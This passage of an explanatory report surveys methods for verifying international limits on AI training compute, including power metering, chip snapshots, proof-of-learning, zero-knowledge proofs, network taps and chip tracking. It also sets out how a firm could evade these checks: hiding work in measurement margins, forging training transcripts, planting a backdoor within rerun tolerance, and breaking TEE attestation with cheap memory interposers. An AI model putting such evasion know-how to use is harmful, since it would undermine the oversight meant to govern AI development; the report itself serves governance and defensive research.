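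hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead saved] ÷ r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one could use. The overhead is energy for things other than computing, such as fans. Suppose a declared operation could use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy and a hidden one as little as 0.5. The firm could then hide one operation for each one it declared, even without saving any overhead. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

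Using measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden operations equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It is an upper limit that a real machine may not be able to reach, but they built a schedule of work that used the expected amount of energy while hiding operations equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity.

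At full speed, the firm's 10,000 GPUs could perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. If the firm could hide the same fraction of that, 0.41, it could hide about 10^25 FLOP, enough to reach the EU threshold. Kimpson and colleagues' tightest limit on the fraction was 0.059, or about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP here, which is still above the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. To get it that low, the verifier must be able to rerun the declared work under the same conditions and measure how much energy it needs.

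## Can hardware records show that a training run followed the rules?

An inspector who can rerun some of a firm's declared work can check its results as well as its energy use. Rerunning work is most useful for checking training. Suppose an agreement allows the translation firm to train a model with up to 10^25 FLOP but forbids it to train on a particular collection of cyberattack code. The inspector cannot tell from the finished weights how much computing went into them or which data the firm used, and so needs a record of the run and a way to check that it is true.

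### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme for this that rival states could use on each other. (Chinchilla is a large language model.) In a large run, each chip holds part of the weights, called a shard, and updates it at every training step. A copy of one shard from the middle of a run therefore depends on all the training up to that point. The scheme has six steps:

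1. Countries that make AI chips keep a register of who owns each one.
2. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's examples, a chip's firmware briefly stops the chip and copies its shard to the firm's storage. The firmware also hashes the shard and keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to.
3. For every run, the firm saves a training transcript. This contains the data in the order of training, the settings, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The inspector receives only hashes of it.
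4. The inspector picks chips at random from the register. She checks each chip's serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the firm identifies the transcript of the run that produced the shard.
6. The two sides load that transcript onto a cluster of computers that both trust and that has no outside connection. They rerun some segments of the training, each from one checkpoint to the next. If the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints, a program checks the transcript against the rules.

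The snapshots have to be taken at random times. If the firm knew when the next one was due, it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

Only the snapshots and the shared cluster need trusted hardware. The chip must reject firmware that lacks the snapshot function, block a return to older versions, and protect the stored hashes. An H100 already checks firmware signatures, but Nvidia would have to write and sign firmware that takes the snapshots. Shavit expects that a state with unlimited access to a chip could defeat attestation, so he also relies on the visit in step 4, which is meant to find the physical damage that most such attacks leave.

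The cluster may be harder to arrange than the firmware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and want work on it to start early. They also suggest a FlexHEG, the sealed unit with a second processor, could take the snapshots. They think one version could be ready to retrofit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

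The rest of the scheme runs on ordinary equipment, since developers already save checkpoints in case a run crashes, and anyone can hash a file. But Shavit presents the scheme as a set of open problems. The firmware has to identify which part of the memory holds weights, and it has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation. Until someone solves this, he would exempt some chips, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the firm submits to monitoring.

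### How many chips must the inspector check?

If a share f of the chips took part in an undeclared run, and the inspector picks n chips at random, the probability that she picks at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the firm used 100 of its 10,000 GPUs, or 1 per cent. A sample of 300 then gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. This holds only under certain conditions:

- The register lists every chip. The inspector cannot pick a chip she does not know about.
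- She picks each chip independently of the others.
- The firm cannot clear or replace a chip after learning that she has picked it.
- Every chip that took part carries evidence of the run, and she recognises it.

The inspector needs to choose each GPU independently because the GPUs used for a run may sit together in a few racks. If the firm used the 72-GPU racks that Nvidia now sells, the 100 GPUs would fit into two of its 139 racks. An inspector who saved time by checking all 288 GPUs in four racks picked at random would find the run only about 6 per cent of the time.

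Some chips will also lack evidence because snapshots are taken at random times. With one every ten days on average, a chip that spends 30 days on a run has a 95 per cent chance (1 − e^(−3)) of recording at least one. This lowers the inspector's overall chance of detection only slightly, to 94 per cent. The FLOP limit is a bigger problem, because a snapshot from before the run crossed the limit does not show a violation. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. The inspector can compensate by setting the limit at half the level she cares about.

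The total number of chips affects the formula only through f, which shrinks as the stock grows because a run of a given size needs a given number of chips. To go from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, the firm would need about 3,900 GPUs at full rated speed, or 39 per cent of its stock. Checking six GPUs a month would give a better than 90 per cent chance of catching it. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Smaller runs take far more inspections to catch. In a stock of 100,000 H100s, a run of about 10^25 FLOP takes 771 inspections a year, and one of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP takes 13,300.

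### Rerunning part of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the method behind step 6 in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to help developers prove that a stolen model was theirs and check training they had paid someone else to do. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each step and hashes of those examples. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps on the same examples and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

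The storage needed is the size of the model times the number of checkpoints. At two terabytes each, 1,000 checkpoints would take up two petabytes, which a large AI company can afford. Computing is a bigger expense, and the verifier cannot rerun everything. If the company cheated in 5 of 1,000 segments and the verifier reran 20 at random, she would have about a 10 per cent chance of catching it. To have a 95 per cent chance, she would have to rerun about 450 segments, nearly half the training.

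Verifiers therefore try to pick out the suspicious segments. Jia and colleagues rerun those in which the weights changed most, because they expect forged steps to make large changes. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses sealed records of the model's errors and the size of each update to choose which segments to check, and demonstrates the whole procedure by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, choosing segments this way cut the median audit time by 49 and 67 per cent when the trainer had used the wrong learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. But a firm that knows how the inspector chooses segments can cheat in those she is least likely to check, and the same method lengthened the audit by 38 per cent when the trainer had skipped updates in segments that did not look suspicious.

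### Why a rerun does not match exactly

Even a rerun that repeats the same training steps on the same data normally gives slightly different weights. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds the result to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the type of chip and the software, and that sometimes changes from one run to the next. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so the differences grow.

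The verifier therefore has to accept a rerun that comes close. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compare the gap between the two results with the distance that training moved the weights:

error = ‖W′ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

Here W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the firm's next checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. An error of 0.01 means W and W′ differ by 1 per cent of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

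The verifier sets the tolerance by repeating honest training several times and measuring how much the results vary. The tolerance must be larger than this variation but much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. The right value depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the number of steps between checkpoints. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody has a precise model of this variation, so nobody knows the best tolerance.

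A firm could hide small changes within the tolerance, such as a few extra training examples, a slightly different learning rate, or an edit to the weights that plants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Each rerun starts from the firm's own checkpoint and does not correct earlier deviations, so the firm could build up a larger change by pushing the weights slightly in the same direction in every segment. Shorter segments allow a tighter tolerance but require more checkpoints.

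The noise can be removed altogether. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU by computing at higher precision than they needed, rounding the intermediate results, and having the trainer share its rounding decisions in close cases. But their largest model had 117 million weights, and they matched results in 32-bit numbers. Frontier developers use 16-bit and 8-bit numbers for speed and may not accept slower arithmetic for an inspection.

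### How forgers beat proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as training the model, because it is hard to run training backwards from the finished weights. Zhang and colleagues then published a forgery that took less. Fang and colleagues, several of whom had designed the original method, found that this forgery worked only if the verifier chose loose settings, which in one case let the weights differ by 10 per cent after 100 steps. They then built forgeries that needed much less computation still and passed under a range of settings. These exploit the verifier's tolerance for noise and the predictable way it chooses what to rerun. They conclude that nobody can prove such a method secure without a better theory of how training works.

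Their forger has the finished model but did not train it, and wants to spend less than honest training would cost. A firm under inspection is in a stronger position because it has the true transcript to start from and might be willing to spend more than the run cost to hide a violation.

However, an inspector can impose rules before training starts, which the owner of a stolen model cannot do to a thief. Shavit would make the firm generate its starting weights from a public random-number program. Otherwise the firm could report one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last had ended. He would also have the chip record a hash of the data and settings at the start, when the firm cannot yet know which weights later snapshots will contain. The inspector can also keep some of her tests secret until the firm has committed to its transcript.

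### Proving which data went in, and which did not

Choi and colleagues developed these precautions into a set of tests for proving which data produced a model. The firm hashes every example and combines the hashes into a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, and r is a random number that the firm chooses so that it can try more than one run. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the firm later changes one letter in one example, the seed changes, and the new order does not match the checkpoints.

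Choi and colleagues check the fit with little extra computation by relying on a model's tendency to do slightly better on examples it has just seen. For each example, they subtract the model's error on it from the model's average error on unseen examples. The result should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on that example. Testing 1 per cent of the data adds about 1.3 per cent to the run's computation, not counting any segments that the verifier reruns. They tried the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on public models with up to a billion. It exposed transcripts that joined two different runs, contained invented checkpoints or listed more data than the trainer had used. The effect was stronger in larger models but weakened towards the end of training.

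Hidden extra data are harder to catch because the verifier cannot test examples she does not know about, so she has to rerun the training segment that used them. In the experiments, a rerun revealed an extra 50 per cent of similar text, or an extra 5 per cent of a different kind, computer code. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

This is a problem for the firm's claim that it never trained on the cyberattack collection, which is a claim about what the transcript leaves out. Proof-of-learning supports that claim only weakly. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) formally defines a log as valid if every step lands within a tolerance of the recorded weights. More than one list of data may meet that condition. Choi and colleagues cite researchers who forged transcripts of small networks to support false claims about the training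 data. Choi and colleagues' own tests make such forgeries much harder, and could support a claim that the banned collection was not a substantial part of the training data, but not a claim that the firm used none of it.

If the inspector has a copy of the collection, she could also run the memorization test on it. A jump in memorization at some checkpoint would be strong evidence against the firm, but finding no jump would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the effect fades as training continues. The firm could also have another model rewrite the banned code and then truthfully list the new version, so someone has to inspect the listed data itself.

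Neither Shavit's method nor that of Choi and colleagues can yet handle reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The training data do not exist when the run begins, so the firm cannot commit to them in advance. This is a serious gap because developers of frontier models now use reinforcement learning heavily.

### Recording the run in attested hardware

The firm could train inside a TEE instead of giving the inspector a transcript to check afterwards. An attested program would hash each example as it read the data, and the hardware would sign a record of the starting weights, data, settings and final weights. The inspector would not need to rerun anything or allow for noise. If she had read the program and confirmed that it used only the data it hashed, the record could support a claim that the run used no files from the collection.

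She would then be relying on hardware that the firm holds. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on such training records in 2025. The slowdown from confidential mode seems tolerable on a single server, but the method is still largely unproven on the thousands of GPUs used in a frontier run.

### Proving the run with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs, and it needs no trusted hardware. The prover converts the computation into a large set of equations, commits to the values that solve them, and then answers random challenges that a false solution would almost certainly fail. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing it takes far more work than the original computation.

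*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) traces proofs of training from logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to zkDL and Kaizen, two systems for neural networks. *zkDL* (2023) describes proofs for a network with 10 million weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies proofs of training to fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues prove a test result, not the training, for language models of up to 13 billion weights.

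| Source | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training update, 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen, as Liang and colleagues report it | One training step of VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 17 or 31 seconds, depending on the number of added weights |
| Liang and colleagues | Main operations in one test, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
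| Liang and colleagues | Main operations in one test, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

The times are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different things. Kaizen, for example, also compresses the proofs of many steps into one short proof. Proving 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take more than six months at 15 minutes a step. LoRA is much closer to practical use. Proving 10,000 steps would take about two days at 17 seconds each, and a laptop could check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds.

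Liang and colleagues consider a proof of full training impractical for large language models because it would take too much computation. In their method, the firm commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. The firm then proves the model's score. The proof uses a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so the score may differ slightly from the deployed model's. The auditor would learn nothing about which data the firm used or how much computing it did.

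A proof of the training itself would show that the committed data and settings produced exactly the committed weights, so the firm could not hide a violation within an allowed margin of error. For now, such proofs are realistic only for fine-tuning. Because a fine-tuned model inherits whatever its parent learned, Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for the parent. Without one, the firm could give a valid proof of its fine-tuning even if the parent had been trained on the banned collection.

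## How could an inspector know that no computing was left out?

The firm can prove things about the models and training runs it declares, but the inspector also needs to know how much other work the firm's chips could have done. Attestation does not meet this requirement, called completeness, because the firm can run an unreported virtual machine beside the attested one. On a server with eight GPUs, the firm could attach six to the virtual machine that runs version 7 of the translation program and the other two to a virtual machine it never reports.

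### How small a gap matters

In Gloria Z's example, the firm hides 1 per cent of its computing, or 100 of its 10,000 GPUs. At full rated speed, these would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 116 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take 289 days. The inspector can also work backwards from the limit to the largest share of the GPUs she can afford to leave unexplained:

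share = limit ÷ (GPUs × speed × utilisation × time)

Over a year at 40 per cent utilisation, this comes to 0.8 per cent for a limit of 10^24 FLOP and 8 per cent for the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The most detailed study of how to close the gap is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews. It covers only large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of AI chips working for several months. Both the 100 GPUs in the example and the 800 that make up 8 per cent of the firm's stock fall well below that. A method could therefore meet the paper's standard and still miss the run that worries Gloria Z.

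Baker and colleagues divide the check for completeness into two tasks: finding undeclared work on declared chips, and finding undeclared chips. A firm that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspector does worse. It might also split a violation between declared and undeclared chips to stay under the limit for each task, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each task than for the total.

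### Accounting for every chip's time

An inspector can check for hidden computing on declared chips by accounting for their time. For example, 10,000 GPUs have 7.2 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. The inspector works out how many hours the declared jobs needed and subtracts them from that total, which gives the most GPU-hours the firm could have hidden on these chips.

The difficulty is in converting a job into hours:

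hours needed = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × utilisation)

Suppose the firm says that its inference ran at 30 per cent utilisation and filled the whole month. If the inspector believes a well-run service could have reached 33 per cent, the same work would have needed only 30/33 of the hours, which leaves 9 per cent of the month unexplained. A disagreement of three percentage points is therefore enough to exceed even the looser limit. Baker and colleagues report that real utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, hardware and software. Because an honest firm with inefficient software would appear to be hiding computing, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help it reach the assumed efficiency.

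They propose two other ways to account for the computing. The inspector could estimate the total number of operations from power readings, although Kimpson and colleagues' results show how imprecise such estimates are. Or she could count only the hours in which a chip's power use matches the pattern expected from the declared job. The second method avoids guessing the utilisation, but the firm might be able to complete the job in fewer hours while keeping the same power pattern.

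An inspector would also need evidence that GPUs were idle when the log shows no jobs. A translation service, for example, is busy during the day and quiet at night. A power meter could show that a GPU was idle, as could the memory challenges that Monfared and colleagues tested. GPUs may also run non-AI work, such as physics simulations, which would need separate checks or have to move to other chips.

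The firm could also fill the accounts with work it never did. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including:

- logging the same job more than once;
- declaring a program that contains useless calculations, then skipping them in practice;
- declaring a large model whose answers a cheaper method can predict.

To counter these, the inspector could search for near-duplicate jobs, examine the code for useless calculations, and demand the model's intermediate results as well as its answers. Useless calculations seem the hardest of the three to catch.

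An inspector can make a false account harder to maintain by comparing several kinds of readings, such as power use and network traffic. Gloria Z points out that a cheating operator would have to keep all the readings consistent with that account.

### Limiting the network instead of reading it

Scher and Thiergart favour the cruder measure of restricting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text, but not the updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. They think this would need physical access to the site but only minor changes to existing equipment, and the inspector would not have to see any code.

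For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. A link limited to one megabyte per second would take more than two days to send it, but could carry about 250,000 tokens of text every second. Developers are finding ways to train with less communication, so the limit might have to come down over time.

The bandwidth limit does not restrict training inside the group. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 128 chips running at full speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days without any outside link. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take them two and a half years. Bandwidth limits therefore look useful for enforcing a threshold like the EU's, but MIRI's limit would require much smaller groups.

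### Recomputing a sample of the answers

The inspector can check that logged inference happened by rerunning randomly chosen entries. As with training, rounding differs between GPUs. A language model also generates each token partly at random, so rerunning a genuine entry can give a quite different answer. If the firm records the seed, the number used to generate the random choices, the inspector can repeat those choices.

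*DiFR* (2025) describes a test built on this. For each possible next token, the model computes a score ℓ. The program adds a random number g from the seed, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier computes the totals herself and measures how far the firm's token falls short of her own choice:

δ = (ℓ + T × g) for her token − (ℓ + T × g) for the firm's token

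Suppose her totals are 8.31 for "house" and 8.30 for "home", and the firm's log records "home". The gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If the log records "tree", with a total of 3.20, the gap is 5.11, and a different model or setting probably produced it. The method works with vLLM, a common inference program, without modifying it. In tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, it detected every misconfiguration within a few thousand tokens. It detected the major ones even when the verifier used a different kind of GPU. But a few thousand tokens amount to several long answers, so a firm that substituted another model only occasionally would be harder to catch.

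In *TOPLOC* (2025), the firm instead stores a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values. Unlike an ordinary hash, the fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences. It takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a service that produces a billion tokens a day would store about 8 gigabytes each day. In its developers' own tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the number format and raised no false alarms.

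*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of this method, in which a project trained a model by reinforcement learning and ran the inference on machines it did not control or trust. Checking a batch was up to 100 times faster than generating it, because a checker who already has the whole answer can process its tokens together instead of one by one. The project could check a random sample, reward valid work and penalise invalid work. The reward gave contributors a reason to skip work, but a state would have a much stronger motive to hide a military model.

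The number of checks the inspector needs doesn't depend on how busy the service is. If every check would catch a false entry, and n checks find none, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3/n of the entries are false. With 3,000 clean checks a day, that limit is about 0.1 per cent. Her chance of picking an entry should be proportional to the GPU-hours the firm claims for it, because otherwise the firm could put most of its invented work into a few huge entries that she would probably never pick.

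Recomputation can't reveal a job that has no entry in the log. It helps show that the log is complete by stopping the firm from using false entries to account for GPU-hours it spent on unlogged jobs, but the inspector still has to know how many GPU-hours there were and how efficiently the chips used them.

### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

The inspector needs somewhere secure to rerun the sampled work, because it includes customers' messages and the firm's weights. Gloria Z suggests using a matching confidential virtual machine, which again requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. In 2026, a researcher circulated a working draft of a system for rival states that doesn't require this trust. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, only simple optical parts that contain no computing logic and that either side can examine in a laboratory.

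The system divides the data centre into groups of AI chips, and each group can communicate with the outside only through monitored fibres. For inference, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips. The system works as follows:

1. A splitter in each fibre copies the light to a network tap, a small device that hashes everything passing through. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the firm stores the data itself.
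2. A second splitter copies the tap's output back to the firm, which recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap isn't sending out anything else.
3. The firm's own equipment receives the hashes and retransmits them, which removes any message hidden in the timing or colour of the light. The inspector's tap gets a copy so that it can confirm that the hashes are unchanged.
4. The firm labels the hashes, for example by stating that a certain stretch of traffic contains the answer to a certain request.
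5. The inspector picks some hashes at random. The firm must put the matching data into an isolated cluster on its own site.
6. Each side reruns the work on its own equipment in the cluster. A small, simple computer gives the inputs to a fast AI chip but withholds the firm's claimed answer, so even a compromised chip cannot just copy it. If the two sides' results agree, only a short verdict leaves the cluster.

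The hashes are commitments. Once the inspector has them, the firm can't change the stored data without her noticing. The aim is for her to explain nearly everything that leaves a group of chips by recomputing it from what went in. The recomputation needs to be exact, because otherwise the firm could hide information in small variations that she would attribute to rounding. The draft proposes recording the details that affect rounding. For inference, the only one that keeps changing is the batch size, the number of requests that the chip processes together.

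An undeclared job could still run inside a group. A group of 300 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s each would reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days at full speed, and the taps would record nothing unusual until the firm tried to use the results. The draft relies on catching those results as they leave the group, with shielding to prevent transmission by radio or through the power lines. It also suggests periodically filling the chips' memory with random data, which would erase any hidden work. Memory challenges would then confirm that no space was left for it. This would take tens of minutes for a group's main memory and several hours for its disks.

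Training is harder to monitor this way than inference. A large run exchanges data across many groups, so the inspector would need either a much bigger enclosure or taps on the fast links inside it. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on these links could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so it could keep only a sample. They add that nobody has worked out how to tell from such a sample whether a cluster ran only the declared program. Confidential computing also makes monitoring harder, because the inspector cannot read data from an encrypted link without the firm's key.

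An attested log produced by the chip would avoid many of these difficulties. Baker and colleagues outline one in which the chip's permanent firmware signs a certificate for every job and keeps a count of the certificates in protected storage. If the count is 412 and the firm hands over 410 certificates, two jobs are missing. Running a job in a second virtual machine would not keep it out of the count, because the firmware runs beneath both machines. But the scheme works only if the firm can never run the chip without the firmware. The firmware must also recognise weights and training data that the firm has disguised, which remains an unsolved problem.

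| | Complete log kept by the chip | Network taps and an isolated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector must trust | The chip's maker, its firmware and its secret key | Optical parts, her own small computers, and physical security at the site |
| What has to change | New firmware, and perhaps new chips | Added taps, shielding and a small cluster; the AI chips stay |
| Cost | $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, if their security proves inadequate | A target of under 10 per cent of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1 per cent |
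| What could escape | Work on a chip whose protection the firm has broken | Work whose results stay inside a group or leave by an unmonitored route |
| What exists | Attestation is on sale; the complete log exists only on paper | Ordinary network taps are on sale; the full system exists only on paper |

Some costs in the table are more certain than others. The $120 billion is a worst case calculated by simple multiplication, while the figure for the taps is a requirement in the draft that no prototype has yet shown can be met. The draft's goal of installation within weeks or months also seems optimistic, because its special taps and isolated clusters have not yet been built or tested against attacks. The advantage of this approach is that a flawed tap can be replaced, whereas a flaw in an AI chip's silicon may last as long as the chip.

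### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues would not rely on either system alone. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle check declared work and search for undeclared work and chips.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Untrusted suppliers, and flaws that may require new chips |
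| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Signs of more computing than the declared jobs needed, with reruns to check those jobs | Wide margins of error, and a need for trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
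| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Of the six layers, on-chip evidence could eventually have the smallest margin of error, because with the others inspectors have to infer from outside what a chip is doing. It is also among the least ready. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips, or in the next generation, would withstand a determined state. They expect that firms and states could get around all three technical layers until much more research has been done. The three layers that depend on people could start soonest.

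Whistleblowers need a safe way to talk to the verifier. The firm could send all relevant staff on regular visits to an office run by the verifier, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. A hidden run on 100 GPUs would need far fewer people, and the number will fall further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

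The six layers also depend on one another. Power meters are of little use unless someone has recomputed the declared jobs. Chips that block undeclared work don't prevent it on older chips without that feature, so inspectors would have to find those by other means. But defeating a technical layer takes engineers, and each one is a possible whistleblower.

### Finding undeclared chips and sites

Every method so far depends on the inspector knowing where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory. Finding a secret data centre is harder than counting chips, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so no single site has to be large.

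Tracking would start with a register of each chip's owner and location. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology and could begin once governments agreed to allow access. Chips might one day also report their own location. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using serial numbers or other identifiers that are hard to copy.

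To find chips that were never listed, the inspector has to compare the register with the factories' production records. Chips sold before the register began are harder to find, because their owners would have to come forward or somebody would have to trace them through old sales. One study cited by Baker and colleagues estimates that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. The 100 GPUs in Gloria Z's example would be about 0.0025 per cent of that and would fit in 13 servers.

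Baker and colleagues suggest that small owners could be exempt from tracking. But Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, since a state could link several exempt sites into one large training run. Exempting small owners would make an agreement easier to accept, but it would also give states an obvious way to cheat.

Other evidence can point inspectors to a hidden site. Data centres need specialised equipment besides chips, so suppliers' records may show deliveries to an unexplained address, and financial audits may show unexplained spending. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat. During construction, inspectors can compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues treat these methods as supplements because a state could evade each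 of them, for instance by building underground or underwater. But evasion also carries risks. For example, few companies have built underwater data centres, and their staff would know about the project.

National intelligence agencies can search for undeclared computing without the suspected state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies rather than through its own work. Countries with weaker agencies would have to rely on stronger ones. Baker and colleagues expect that, under an agreement between the United States and China, a third country could trust each of the two to watch the other, because each would have a strong interest in exposing a violation.

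## Does attestation hold when the chip's owner is the adversary?

Some ways to show that the firm's log is complete depend on a chip that signs accurate reports inside the firm's own building. Companies designed attestation for an easier situation. A bank that rents a server may worry that the cloud company's staff will read its data, but it doesn't expect them to open the machine and attach probes, because the cloud company depends on its reputation and would gain little.

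The translation firm owns its servers, so it can spend months on one machine and ruin several while practising. It can also hire specialists, and a state that backs it may have influence over the company that made the chips. The firm can start with whichever of its own chips is weakest, whereas someone who wants a bank's data has to break the machine that holds it.

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do and which parts of the system work as intended. The usual one for confidential computing assumes that the attacker controls all the software on the host machine but that the processor is sound. Chantasantitam and colleagues made this assumption about both the Intel CPU and the H100 in their attested tests of AI models. Nvidia's threat model allows for a somewhat stronger attacker. According to Gu and colleagues, this attacker can tap the link between CPU and GPU, replace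 the graphics board's firmware or pull the GPU out of the server, but can't open the chip's package. Nvidia's model also doesn't guarantee that the machine will respond at all, so an inspection agreement would have to specify what a missing report means.

### Three attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption that a CPU's TEE relies on. All three use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to the CPU's deterministic encryption, which always produces the same encrypted result for the same data at the same address until the key changes. An observer who cannot decrypt the memory can still see when a value recurs, and may be able to work out what it stands for. The third attack, WireTap, built a dictionary matching encrypted results to their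 values, according to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025).

| Attack | Processors | What the device did | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Recorded encrypted memory traffic | Data under the protection of SGX |
| Battering RAM | Intel third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Made several addresses lead to one place in memory | Data under the protection of SGX |
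| TEE.fail | Intel fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5, with the newer DDR5 memory | Recorded encrypted memory traffic | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

Intel's notice says that TEE.fail also applies to its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and assembled them with only tweezers and a simple soldering iron. A press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* says the attack takes three minutes. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. A firm that owns the chips already has both physical access and control of the software, a combination that someone sneaking into a cloud company's data centre may find hard to get.

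The Intel result is more damaging for attestation. Chuang and colleagues took the attestation key from machines with the status "UpToDate", which means Intel considered them fully patched. They could then sign false reports on any computer. On AMD's processors, they took only keys that a program was using inside the virtual machine, not the attestation key itself. Those keys could still help someone cheat. For example, anyone who extracted the private key behind a connection to WhatsApp's service could run the service's end of that connection somewhere else.

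### How a stolen CPU key defeats the GPU's attestation

Chuang and colleagues also got past Nvidia's attestation, without attacking a GPU. A remote inspector relies on the CPU's report as evidence that a protected virtual machine controls the GPU. The researchers could forge that evidence with a stolen Intel key. They then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, while the actual work ran unprotected. They demonstrated this on two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model.

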